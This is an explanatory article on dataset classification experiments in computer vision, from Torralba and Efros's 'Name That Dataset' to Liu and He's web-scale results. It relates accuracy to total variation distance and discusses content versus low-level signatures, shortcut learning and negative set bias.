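# Dataset Classification Experiments and the Identifying Signatures of Image Collections

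## What is a dataset classification experiment, and what does its accuracy measure?

A dataset classification experiment measures how well a computer program can name the dataset an image came from. The experimenter takes images from several datasets, labels each with the name of its dataset, and trains a classifier on them, which is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. The classifier then has to name the source of images it has never seen. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) introduced the experiment as a game called "Name That Dataset", using twelve datasets that were popular in computer vision at the time. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated it with far larger collections from the web, and its neural network picked the right one of three for 84.7% of unseen images, where guessing would give 33.3%.

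This result is awkward because the makers of such collections usually hope to sample the visual world as a whole, and good samples of the same world should be hard to tell apart. How awkward it is depends on what the percentage measures.

### What an image dataset stands for

An image dataset is a collection of pictures, often with labels or captions, that researchers use to train and test vision programs. In Liu and He's short history, datasets first served to define tasks. The task for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was to sort images into ten classes, and for Caltech-101 it was to sort them into 101 kinds of object. ImageNet made the task harder, with a thousand classes and more than a million images. Soon after 2012, researchers noticed that neural networks trained on ImageNet had learned visual features that helped with different tasks. Researchers then commonly trained a network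 on a large collection first, which is called pre-training, and adapted it to a specific task later.

From then on, researchers valued a collection for how much of the visual world it covered. The three collections behind the 84.7% figure are of this later kind. YFCC holds 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC holds 12 million images with accompanying text from the wider internet, and DataComp holds about a billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, an organisation that crawls and archives the web. The three-way test on them is called YCD, after their initials.

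Torralba and Efros wrote that in the rest of machine learning the dataset is often the whole world of the problem, whereas vision datasets are "supposed to be a representation of the world". Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the visual world, or another dataset, that it should represent. It is distinct from social bias. Liu and He give the example of a collection of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but very unrepresentative of the world. Conversely, if every collection contains the same stereotype to the same degree, the experiment will miss it, because the classifier can't use it to tell the collections apart.

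Dataset classification compares image collections with one another, which avoids having to compare them with the visual world directly. Torralba and Efros considered a direct comparison but gave it up because the visual world would first have to be represented as a dataset, which could itself be biased. The comparison would also require someone to specify an observer and a task, since a person out walking and a bird see different things.

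If two collections were both faithful samples of the same world, no classifier could reliably beat guessing on new images from them. A score clearly above guessing therefore means that at least one collection is unfaithful, though it doesn't identify which. A score no better than guessing doesn't show that either is faithful, because two collections scraped from the same website could share all their faults. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of how models come to rely on unintended cues, assumes that no dataset matches the world's distribution precisely. On that view, a difference between two collections is expected, and the interesting questions are how large it is and what it consists of.

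Torralba and Efros used the word "signature" for whatever made each of their collections identifiable, and the term is still used. A signature is any property of a collection's images that helps to identify the collection. It only has to be more common in one collection than in the others, and need not appear in every image.

### How the experiment runs

The experimenter draws the same number of images from each of N datasets. Liu and He drew a million training images and 10,000 test images at random from each. During training, the network receives each image with the name of its dataset, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to improve its answers. During testing, the network receives one image at a time and must choose one of the N dataset names. Accuracy is the share of correct answers.

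The test set needs equal numbers of images from each dataset, because otherwise a program could score well by always naming the largest one. If the test images came from YFCC, CC and DataComp in proportion to the sizes of those collections, a program that always answered "DataComp" would be right about 90% of the time without looking at any images. With equal numbers from N datasets, blind guessing is right 1/N of the time. This chance level is 50% for two datasets, 33.3% for three and 8.3% for twelve.

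Judging images one at a time is also a deliberate choice, because small differences between collections become obvious in bulk. Suppose a classifier for two datasets is right on only 60% of single images from either one. If it takes a majority vote over 25 images from the same unknown source, it will name the source correctly about 85% of the time, assuming its mistakes on different images are independent. Classifying single images is therefore a harder test, and a high score means that individual images carry strong evidence of their source.

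The test images are held out: they come from the same datasets but are not used in training. Accuracy on the training images would not show that the datasets differ, because a large network can memorise those images along with their labels. As a control, Liu and He drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC alone, so that there was no real difference between them, and trained a network to tell them apart. When the training sets were small enough, the network reached 100% accuracy on the images it had trained on. It scored about 33% on held-out images, which is what guessing would give.

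### From an accuracy to a distance

Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that a random draw from dataset i produces the image x. Here pᵢ describes the process that filled the collection, such as a particular way of crawling and filtering the web, and the stored images are a sample from that process. If pᵢ described only the stored images, a lookup table of their contents would perfectly separate any two finite collections with no image in common. Testing on held-out images ties the measurement to the process, because a lookup table of the training images doesn't contain them.

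With equal numbers from each dataset, the best possible rule is to look at the image x, compare p₁(x), p₂(x) and so on up to p_N(x), and name the dataset with the largest value. No other rule can do better on any image, so none can do better on average. Its accuracy is

best possible accuracy = (1/N) ∫ maxᵢ pᵢ(x) dx

where the integral adds up the largest of the N probabilities over all possible images. Pinelis (2017), in *Exact upper and lower bounds on the misclassification probability*, states the general version, which also covers classes of unequal size, and describes it as essentially a well-known fact.

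To apply the formula to a simple example, suppose that images come in only three kinds and that the classifier's only input is the kind. Dataset A is 50% landscapes, 20% product shots and 30% portraits, while dataset B is 20% landscapes, 50% product shots and 30% portraits. The best rule is to label landscapes "A", product shots "B" and portraits either way. Its accuracy is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 2, or 65%.

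For two datasets the formula turns into a statement about distance. Total variation distance, or TV, is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie: half the integral of |p₁(x) − p₂(x)|. It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. It also equals the largest gap in frequency that any property can show between the two datasets. In the toy case TV is 0.3, and the property "is a landscape" has that gap, at 50% against 20%. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference, and so the integral of the larger one comes to 1 + TV. Halving it gives

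best possible accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

which is 65% again for the toy case. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use the same identity to check how closely artificial data resemble real data. They also spell out a consequence that matters a good deal here. A real classifier can at most equal the best possible one, so for any classifier whatever, TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. A score of 80% on two datasets proves that TV is at least 0.6. A score of 55% proves only that it is at least 0.1. The true distance might be far greater, with a weak classifier failing to find it.

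So a measured accuracy is a lower bound on the difference between datasets. When a newer network scores higher than an older one on the same datasets, the bound is tighter, but the datasets have not changed.

With three or more datasets, accuracy is less tightly linked to TV, but a bound of the same form still holds. Pinelis proves an inequality which implies that, for datasets of equal weight, the average TV over all pairs is at least (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). For 84.7% accuracy on YCD, this lower bound is about 0.77. The formula also allows rough comparisons between experiments with different numbers of datasets. For example, 50% accuracy is chance level with two datasets, so the bound is zero, but with ten datasets it implies an average TV of at least 0.44.

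All of this holds up to sampling error, because the experimenter measures accuracy on a finite number of images. The variance of a measured proportion p on n independent images is about p(1 − p)/n. For 84.7% on the 30,000 held-out images of YCD, the usual 95% margin is ±0.4 percentage points, which is negligible next to the 51 points between the result and chance. This margin doesn't cover the variation from retraining the network. When accuracy is closer to chance, *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) builds sampling error into the bound itself, so that the bound lies below the true TV with a probability chosen in advance.

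Statisticians have their own name for the two-dataset experiment, the classifier two-sample test. A two-sample test is a procedure for deciding whether two batches of data came from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe this one in five steps:

1. Label the examples in one batch 0 and those in the other 1.
2. Shuffle them together and split them into a training part and a test part.
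3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Record its accuracy on the test part.
5. Calculate how often an accuracy that high would occur if both batches had the same source, in which case the correct answers would behave like heads in a series of fair coin tosses.

The idea is older than Lopez-Paz and Oquab's paper; the review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) credits it to Friedman in 2004. In one trial, they applied the test to papers from a machine learning conference. The test wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of runs when both batches contained papers on Bayesian methods, and it detected the difference in every run when one batch contained neuroscience papers instead.

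For web-scale image collections, the yes-or-no result of such a test is of little use, and the accuracy is more informative. On 30,000 images from three datasets, pure guessing would reach 34% accuracy less than one time in a hundred, yet a bias of that size would be too small to worry about.

### Content and nuisance

Total variation distance (TV) includes every difference between two sets of image files, whatever its origin. The pixel values a classifier receives depend both on what the picture shows and on how the file was made and processed. A content difference is a difference in what the pictures show, such as their objects, scenes and composition; many papers call it semantic bias. A low-level signature is a trace left by capture, compression, resizing or storage.

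Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, express this distinction in symbols. They treat each image as a pair (S, N), where S is the semantic signal, or content, and N (not the number of datasets) is the nuisance, or everything else. The best classifier for the ordinary experiment compares the probabilities of the whole pair under each dataset. Someone who cares only about content would want the accuracy of a classifier that compares the probabilities of S alone. Nobody can compute that accuracy directly, because image files don't separate content from nuisance. The two can also be hard to tell apart. A blurred background, for example, comes from the lens but is also part of how a photographer composes a portrait.

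The ordinary accuracy implies little about the content-only accuracy. The best classifier on the whole pair does at least as well as the best classifier on content, because it can ignore the nuisance. It also does at least as well as the trained network that an experimenter measures. The network's accuracy can therefore be higher or lower than that of the best content-only classifier, and a result of 84.7% is compatible with a large content difference or with none.

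An artificial example illustrates the second possibility. Suppose we split a dataset at random into two halves, so that their content differs only by chance. We then set the last binary digit of a hundred pixels in every image of the first half to match a fixed pattern. Each change shifts a brightness value by at most one step out of 255, which no human eye would notice, and the pattern will practically never occur by chance in the other half. The two distributions no longer overlap, so TV is 1, and a classifier that finds the pattern scores 100%. Saleknia and Sabokrou contend that the original size of the image files leaves a mark of this general kind in the web-scale collections.

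Testing on more held-out images does not show which kind of cue a network has used, because those images contain the same cues. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with a simple network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. At least three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, fitted the original images equally well, and only images that broke the arrangement could show which one the network had learned.

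Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. Here, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails where the cue and the label no longer go together. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what the model is supposed to learn, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates with a bird classifier. If a photographer's signature appears on every photograph of a waterbird and on none of the photographs of landbirds, a model can sort the birds by looking for the signature. That correlation comes from how the images were gathered, and it will not hold for anyone else's pictures.

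Dataset classification is an unusual case under this definition because the label is the image's source. A network that uses a compression trace to identify the source has done its task correctly. The trace misleads only an experimenter who interprets the score as a measure of content. The same trace can become a true shortcut when another model, trained to recognise birds or diseases, uses it in place of the bird or the disease.

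### Two cues at once

Researchers can test which cue matters by removing one and measuring how far the accuracy drops, but the drop is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose that there are two datasets and that each image offers two cues, its size and its content. For images from either dataset, size points to the right dataset 80% of the time and content does so 60% of the time, and the two cues err independently.

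| Size cue | Content cue | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 48% |
| right | wrong | 32% |
| wrong | right | 12% |
| wrong | wrong | 8% |

When the size and content cues agree, the classifier gives the answer they share. When they disagree, size is correct in 32 cases out of 44, so the best classifier should always follow the size cue. It is then correct on 48% + 32% = 80% of images, the same score as size alone. The content cue does carry information about the dataset, and the classifier has full access to it, but it adds nothing to the accuracy. Without the size cue, the best classifier scores 60%.

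The general rule for combining such independent cues goes back to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982, and Berend and Kontorovich (2013) analyse it in detail in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. It gives each cue a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the cue is right. Here size has weight log 4, about 1.39, and content has weight log 1.5, about 0.41, so the rule always follows size when the two disagree. Even three independent content cues, each right 60% of the time, would have less combined weight than size. Adding a fourth would change the rule's answer only on images where all four contradict size, and would raise overall accuracy from 80% to just 80.5%.

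The accuracies of separate cues therefore do not add up. Above the chance level of 50%, size alone adds 30 points and content alone adds 10, but together they add only 30. Removing a cue also lowers accuracy by less than that cue adds on its own. Accuracy falls by 20 points without size and does not change without content. An experimenter who erased the content and saw the score stay at 80% would be wrong to conclude that the two collections show the same things, because a strong cue hides a weaker one.

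The weaker cue does affect the classifier's confidence. The best classifier is right 86% of the time when size and content agree, but only 73% of the time when they disagree. A well-calibrated network's probabilities would reflect this difference, which is a reason to look at more than overall accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab likewise recommend inspecting the probabilities for individual examples to see where two distributions differ.

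Suppose dataset A contained only large landscapes and small portraits, and dataset B only small landscapes and large portraits, all in equal numbers. Size alone and content alone would each score 50%, but the two together would score 100%. *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (Cover, 1974) discusses cases in which ranking even independent measurements by their separate accuracies picks the wrong pair.

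The accuracy measured after removing a cue also depends on whether the experimenter trains a new classifier. In the 80-and-60 example, a classifier trained on the intact images has learned to classify by size. If the experimenter scrambles the sizes of only the test images, the classifier still relies on size, which no longer indicates the dataset, and scores 50%. To get the 60% that content can support, the experimenter has to remove the size cue from the training images too and train again.

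## What did the 2011 "Name That Dataset" experiment find?

Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier on images from twelve datasets, and it identified the correct dataset for 39% of test images, compared with 8% by chance. It succeeded partly because the datasets differ in subject matter, with some showing single objects and others whole streets. To control for this, they ran a test using only images of cars, and the classifier still did far better than chance.

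### The twelve datasets

Torralba and Efros describe the history of these collections as a series of reactions, with each new dataset's makers trying to correct the faults of earlier ones. COIL-100 shows a hundred household objects on a black background. The makers of Corel and 15 Scenes instead used professional photographs of complex scenes. The makers of Caltech-101 rejected professional photography, gathering pictures through Google and cleaning the results by hand. Most of those pictures have one object in the middle, so the makers of MSRC and LabelMe collected scenes with many objects. PASCAL VOC was a reaction to lax standards of training and testing. Tiny Images, ImageNet and SUN09 are far larger collections from the internet, made in response to datasets that were too small for the complexity of the real world. The remaining two are Caltech-256, a successor to Caltech-101, and UIUC's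 database of grey-scale side views of cars.

Some of the regularities in these collections are visible without a classifier. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, by Ponce, Berg and colleagues, includes composites that Torralba made by averaging all the images in each of a hundred Caltech-101 categories. Many of the categories were easy to recognise from their averages, which would have been nearly uniform blurs if the objects had varied in position and pose. Averages for the ten categories of the 2006 PASCAL challenge were much closer to a blur, which suggests that its makers had succeeded in adding variety.

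### The classifier and its four descriptors

Torralba and Efros trained a classifier on 1,000 random images from the training portion of each dataset and tested it on 300 random images from each test portion, repeating the test 20 times. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each number describing an image by a learned weight and adds up the results. Slides from their talk, reproduced in University of Washington's *CSE 590V* (2011), describe twelve of these machines, each separating one dataset from the other eleven. Training sets the weights to make the gap between the two sides as wide as possible. The surface in the middle of the gap is the decision boundary, and the machine classifies images far from it with confidence.

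The list of numbers is called a descriptor, and in 2011 researchers still designed most descriptors by hand. Torralba and Efros tried four:

- a grey-scale thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels
- a colour thumbnail of the same size
- gist, which summarises the layout of a scene by recording how strong the edges of each orientation and scale are in different parts of the image
- a bag of visual words, which sorts small patches of the image by their pattern of edge directions and counts how many there are of each sort, ignoring where they appear

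All four descriptors discard much of the information in an image. A grey thumbnail, for instance, keeps only 1,024 numbers, which a linear classifier can combine only as a weighted sum.

### What 39% accuracy implied

The 39% accuracy came from the best descriptor. By Pinelis's inequality, it implies that the average total variation distance between pairs of the twelve datasets is at least 0.33. The true distance is probably larger, because accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as the training set grew to 1,000 images per dataset.

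Torralba and Efros also printed a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the classifier gave each answer for images from each dataset. The classifier tended to confuse datasets of whole scenes, such as LabelMe and SUN09, with one another, and did the same with datasets of individual objects, such as ImageNet and the two Caltech collections. This grouping can't account for the whole score. A classifier that recognised only the group and guessed among its members would be right one time in six, or about 17%, however the twelve datasets were divided between the two groups. The matrix also had a clear diagonal, meaning that correct answers stood out for individual datasets, and Torralba and Efros took this as evidence that each dataset has its own signature.

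COIL-100 and UIUC were outliers. COIL-100 consists of laboratory pictures that look unlike the images in the other datasets. UIUC's test images differ in kind from its training images, so its result is weak evidence of whether UIUC is recognisable.

Most people in Torralba and Efros's laboratories scored more than 75% when they played the game, but their scores aren't comparable with the classifier's 39%. The players saw three images from each dataset at once, and these were unusually easy to recognise because they were the ones the classifier had placed furthest from its decision boundaries. The players also had to match twelve sets of images to twelve names, so each confident match narrowed the choices for the rest. They worked in object and scene recognition and were familiar with many of the collections. Torralba and Efros later ran the game at a conference poster session, where the computer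 vision researcher Lana Lazebnik won with a perfect score. They did not report how well people do on single images picked at random.

### The control with cropped cars

The datasets differed largely because their makers had different purposes. Some wanted urban scenes and others rural landscapes, and some used professional photographs while others used amateur snapshots. To reduce the effect of these choices, Torralba and Efros cropped the cars from five datasets in which annotators had drawn a box around each car (PASCAL, ImageNet, SUN09, LabelMe and Caltech-101). A classifier correctly named the source of a cropped car 61% of the time, against a chance level of 20%.

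This implies an average total variation distance of at least 0.51. The figure for whole images is lower, at 0.33, but the difference doesn't show that cropping made the collections more distinct, because the control used only five of the twelve datasets.

The most recognisable cars hinted at what the classifier had used. Those from Caltech-101 were mostly side views, while ImageNet's included many racing cars. PASCAL's cars appeared from unusual angles. The cars from SUN09 and LabelMe looked alike, except that small objects often hid part of the LabelMe cars. These content differences show that two collections can differ in how they depict an object as well as in which objects they include.

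The control is stronger evidence that the score is real than of what causes it. Cropping a photograph removes most of the surroundings but keeps its sharpness, noise and compression, which a person comparing the crops by eye would easily miss.

### Four causes of bias

Torralba and Efros saw "a bit of a vicious cycle" in the history of datasets, in which researchers reject existing collections as biased and then build new ones with much the same biases in a different form. They thought the field did not clearly understand where bias comes from, and proposed four causes. Their immediate purpose was to explain why programs trained to recognise objects in one dataset did much worse on others.

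Selection bias arises when the makers of a dataset prefer particular kinds of image, such as street scenes, nature scenes or the results of internet keyword searches. Downloading pictures from the internet doesn't avoid it, because people photograph some things much more than others. The slides from Torralba and Efros's talk contrast holiday pictures of Paris on Flickr with Google Street View images of the city.

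Capture bias comes from the way people take pictures. The best-known example is putting the object in the centre. Torralba and Efros also found that almost all the mugs in a Google image search had the handle on the right. Photographers everywhere share some of these habits, and dataset classification can't detect a bias that all the datasets share.

Label bias occurs when categories are vague and different people give different names to the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". Tommasi, Tuytelaars and Caputo (2014), in *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis*, found many inconsistent labels when they tried to merge twelve datasets. A "bat" was usually a flying mammal, but in SUN it was sports equipment. A "saddle" belonged to a horse in Caltech-256 and to a bicycle in SUN. Label bias strongly affects a program that learns to recognise bats, but it has no direct effect on dataset classification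 because the classifier never receives the category labels. It can have an indirect effect if the labels determine which pictures enter the collection.

Negative set bias concerns the images that don't show the object a program is learning to recognize. A program learns what a car is partly from pictures without cars, and these can only be a small sample of everything that isn't a car. Torralba and Efros give the example of boats, which nearly always appear with water in photographs. A program could learn to detect water instead of boats unless its training data included plenty of rivers, lakes and seas without boats.

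The four causes leave out what happens to an image file after the picture is taken, but Tommasi, Tuytelaars and Caputo count later processing, such as filtering, as a source of bias. They also note that the makers of Caltech-256 had already warned that a program might learn a collection's characteristic image size instead of the objects in it.

### The negative set experiment

Torralba and Efros thought that researchers paid the least attention to negative set bias, and they tested it directly. They used six datasets with boxes around cars and people. For each dataset and object, they trained a detector on 100 examples of the object and 1,000 negatives, all from that dataset. They then tested each detector twice on examples of the object from the same dataset. In one test the negatives also came from that dataset, and in the other they came from all six datasets combined. Both tests used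 the same number of negatives so that guessing would do equally well in each.

The scores below are average precision, which reaches 100 when the detector ranks every true example above every negative one.

| Dataset | Car, own negatives | Car, combined negatives | Person, own negatives | Person, combined negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
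| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

For SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, the combined negatives lowered the score by 15% to 22%. The detectors had learned to separate cars or people from the other contents of their own dataset, and some of the unfamiliar negatives looked enough like the object to mislead them. ImageNet showed no drop, which Torralba and Efros attributed to the variety of its negatives. But they thought Caltech-101 and MSRC held up because their objects are too easy to detect. Each test run contained only ten examples of the object, so the smaller differences, including ImageNet's slight rise, may be noise.

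### The same test with features from a neural network

Within a few years, descriptors taken from neural networks had outperformed hand-designed ones. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a network to sort ImageNet pictures into a thousand categories, froze it, and used the outputs of its later layers as descriptors for other tasks. They also asked whether these descriptors would capture what a picture shows and ignore the look of a particular dataset. If so, it should become harder to name the dataset a picture came from.

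Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, found the opposite. They repeated the 2011 test with twelve datasets, again using 1,000 training images from each, 300 test images and a linear support vector machine, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They compared the network features with a bag of visual words similar to the one from 2011. Only some of the datasets, mainly Caltech-101, Caltech-256, PASCAL, SUN and ImageNet, were also in the 2011 test, so the scores are not comparable with the 39%. They published the scores only as curves, without exact figures, but the network features clearly separated the datasets much better than the visual words did. Since the images and the type of classifier were the same, the improvement must have come from the descriptor.

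Three of the collections were easy to name with either descriptor, because their makers had photographed objects under controlled conditions. One of these, ETH80, shows toys against a blue background. The network features helped most with PASCAL, SUN and two smaller sets of photographs. They also reduced confusion among Caltech-256, ImageNet and Bing, a collection of uncleaned web search results.

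The datasets in this test covered different categories. One contained only animals, for example, so a classifier could do well on it by recognising animals. Tommasi and colleagues therefore ran a second test on Caltech-256, Bing, SUN and ImageNet, using only the 40 categories that all four share and the same number of images per category from each. The classifier was again more accurate with network features. SUN, which shows whole scenes, was easy to separate with either descriptor, and network features made the other three easier to tell apart. The longer version of the paper shows ImageNet pictures that the classifier attributed to Caltech-256 when it used visual words but classified correctly when it used network features. Tommasi and colleagues find these errors understandable, given the white backgrounds and standard poses typical of Caltech-256.

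This result rules out the list of categories as the whole explanation, but other explanations remain possible. The network had learned its features from ImageNet, one of the four datasets, which may have made ImageNet pictures easier to spot. The files also differed in size, and Tommasi and colleagues reported in 2014 that some of the collections' files were JPEGs and others PNGs. To compute the network features, the researchers stretched or squeezed every image to 256 by 256 pixels, which distorted the images by different amounts depending on their original shape.

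### When recognisable datasets still agree about cars

How easily a classifier can tell two datasets apart turned out to be a poor guide to whether a detector for a particular object, trained on one, will work on the other. The classifier almost never confused ETH80 with MSRCORID, a set of photographs from Microsoft Research. Yet when Tommasi and colleagues used network features to train a car detector on ETH80's toys, it had an average precision of 90.9 on MSRCORID's real cars, up from 25.2 with visual words. A cow detector trained on the same dataset's toys scored only 5.3 on MSRCORID's cows. Tommasi and colleagues suggest that the cow detector did worse because cows are living animals that change shape, and because the network's original training data included cars but not cows.

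They also repeated the cow test with negatives drawn only from the detector's own training dataset. The MSRCORID detector's score on PASCAL's cows rose from 14.1 to 69.4, so much of its earlier low score had come from failing to reject PASCAL's other contents rather than from failing to recognise the cows. Better features had not cured this negative set bias. These features also combined poorly with a correction method from Khosla, Zhou and colleagues' *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012). The method usually helped with visual words, but with the network's features it did worse than simply pooling the datasets.

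In all of these tests, Tommasi and colleagues kept the network frozen and trained only the linear classifier that used its outputs. Liu and He point out that the datasets were also smaller and simpler than today's web-scale collections.

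## How well do modern networks name the dataset, and do they memorise?

Liu and He tested a network on every combination of three from six web-scale collections. Its accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, against a chance level of 33.3%. Memorising the training images can't fully explain this, because the test used other images, so the network must have learned some pattern that recurs throughout each collection. Most of the evidence fits a pattern in what the pictures show, but it also fits one left by file processing.

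### The six collections

To make the task difficult, Liu and He chose six large collections that cover a wide range of subjects and have been used for pre-training. They avoided collections devoted to one kind of scene or object, such as city streets or pets. The six are YFCC, CC, DataComp, WIT, LAION and ImageNet, and the first three make up the YCD test.

YFCC contains about 99 million photographs that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. In *YFCC100M*, Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015) gathered only pictures with a Creative Commons licence, which allows other people to reuse them. They left out files that users had marked as screenshots, and included as many photographs with a recorded location as they could. They drew the rest, about half of the collection, at random from Flickr's Creative Commons photographs. Of the 25 most common cameras in YFCC, 22 are digital single-lens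 reflex models, although iPhones were the most popular cameras on Flickr at the time. Thomee and colleagues suspect that Creative Commons licences attract a particular group of photographers.

CC's images come from the wider web. For *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) collected images with alt-text, a description that web authors can attach to a picture for people who can't see it. They kept only JPEG files of more than 400 pixels whose longer side was at most 2.5 times the shorter. They discarded pictures that triggered a pornography detector or whose text didn't match what an image recognition program found in them. The remaining 12.4 million come from more than 100,000 web domains.

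DataComp and LAION both consist of images with alt-text from Common Crawl's archive. Their makers filtered them with CLIP, an OpenAI network that scores how well an image and a text match. To build LAION, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started with about 50 billion images and removed around 90% of them for low CLIP scores. They kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28, which left 2.3 billion.

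To build *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) assembled a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. They removed sexual and abusive material, blurred people's faces, and kept the 1.4 billion pairs that passed two filters. One filter kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. The other sorted the images into 100,000 groups of similar pictures and kept the groups closest to pictures in ImageNet.

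Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues (2021) built *WIT* from 11.5 million different images in Wikipedia articles across 108 languages, each at least 100 pixels wide and high. They removed maps and tiny icons, which often had little to do with the text beside them, and kept only a fraction of the flags and logos. ImageNet, the oldest of the six, contains 14 million images found by querying search engines with words from a dictionary.

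These rules determine both the subjects and the kinds of file that get into a collection. For example, CC accepts only JPEGs above a certain size, while WIT accepts much smaller images and other formats. Differences in these rules can therefore make two collections differ in both their content and their low-level signatures.

### Accuracy across combinations

Liu and He's standard network was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, which detects local patterns by sliding small filters across an image. It has 27 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on a million images from each collection for as many steps as researchers commonly use for ImageNet. That comes to about 130 passes over YCD's three million training images.

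At test time, Liu and He shrank each image until its shorter side was 256 pixels, then gave the network a 224 by 224 pixel square from the centre. Since every image reached the network at the same size and shape, they conclude that the network couldn't use the original size or shape directly. Saleknia and Sabokrou object that shrinking an image leaves traces of its original size.

The network scored 84.7% on YCD and above 80% on 16 of the 20 possible trios. The exceptions are the four trios that contain both DataComp and LAION. For each of the other four collections, the table compares the score for its trio with that pair to the scores for its other trios.

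| Collection | With DataComp and LAION | In its nine other trios |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 72.1% | 83.9% to 92.7% |
| WIT | 71.5% | 83.6% to 91.3% |
| ImageNet | 68.2% | 82.8% to 92.7% |
| CC | 62.8% | 82.8% to 92.7% |

A network that always recognised YFCC images but had to guess between DataComp and LAION would score 66.7%. The actual scores are close to that, so the network had great difficulty telling DataComp and LAION apart. It still did better than guessing, because an overall score of 72.1% means that it was right about at least 58% of the images from those two collections, even if it recognised every YFCC image.

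Liu and He attribute the confusion between the two datasets to their shared source and shared use of CLIP. An experiment by Gadre and colleagues supports this explanation. They applied LAION's filter to their own pool and trained identical models on equal amounts of data from the filtered pool and from LAION. One model recognised 55.3% of ImageNet pictures and the other 55.7%, so the two sources were nearly interchangeable as training data when filtered the same way.

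How a collection is gathered clearly affects how recognisable it is. But this comparison can't show whether the network used content or low-level signatures, since collections made by the same method tend to be alike in both. Saleknia and Sabokrou point out that the images in DataComp and LAION also have very similar sizes.

The same pair explains most of the results when the test includes more collections. The last column gives the lower bound from Pinelis's inequality on the average total variation distance (TV) between pairs of collections.

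| Collections | Chance | Accuracy | Average TV at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC, CC, DataComp | 33.3% | 84.7% | 0.77 |
| the same and WIT | 25.0% | 79.1% | 0.72 |
| the same and LAION | 20.0% | 67.4% | 0.59 |
| the same and ImageNet | 16.7% | 69.2% | 0.63 |

Accuracy depends more on which collections are in the test than on how many there are. Liu and He describe the task as getting harder as the number of collections grows, and accuracy did fall with the first two additions, with the largest drop coming from LAION. However, it rose by almost two points when they added ImageNet.

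### Older, newer and much smaller networks

The high scores don't depend on recent network designs. Liu and He trained five networks on YCD, beginning with AlexNet, whose success in 2012 started the deep learning boom in computer vision.

| Network | Year of publication | Accuracy on YCD |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 77.8% |
| VGG-16 | 2015 | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 2016 | 83.8% |
| ViT-S | 2021 | 82.4% |
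| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 2022 | 84.7% |

ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. It works quite differently from the convolutional networks but scored about the same. After a decade of progress in architecture, scores were only seven points higher than AlexNet's.

Model size also mattered little. Liu and He shrank ConvNeXt to about 7,000 parameters, less than a thousandth of its usual size, and it still named the right collection for 72.4% of images. Accuracy rose steadily with model size, but the gains shrank.

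*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) reports a similar accuracy of 82.0%, averaged over three fresh samples of images, after training ConvNeXt-Tiny for about a quarter as long. Networks with 5 to 21 million parameters scored slightly lower, between 79.9% and 81.6%. This isn't a fully independent check, because Zhuang Liu co-wrote both papers.

Saleknia and Sabokrou reject Liu and He's interpretation but reproduced their accuracy, which makes the result a more independent check. Their three networks scored between 84.2% and 86.5% on YCD, and between 68.0% and 69.9% on YCD with WIT and LAION added. They used only 10,000 training images from each collection, a hundredth of Liu and He's number, but started with networks that had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet. The three networks made similar mistakes, with YFCC the easiest collection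 to recognise and DataComp the hardest.

### How well people do

Liu and He gave people a test much closer to the network's than Torralba and Efros's game, which had shown players several hand-picked images at once. They asked 20 volunteers, all researchers with a background in machine learning, to name the source of 100 single images each from YCD. The volunteers had no time limit and could browse the labelled training images as much as they liked while deciding.

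The 20 volunteers were right 45.4% of the time on average, which over 2,000 answers is clearly better than guessing. Eleven scored between 40% and 45%, seven between 45% and 50%, and only two above 50%. There is little sign that some volunteers were better at the task than others, because luck alone would spread scores on 100 images by about five points either side of the average. The 14 volunteers with experience in computer vision research did no better than the rest.

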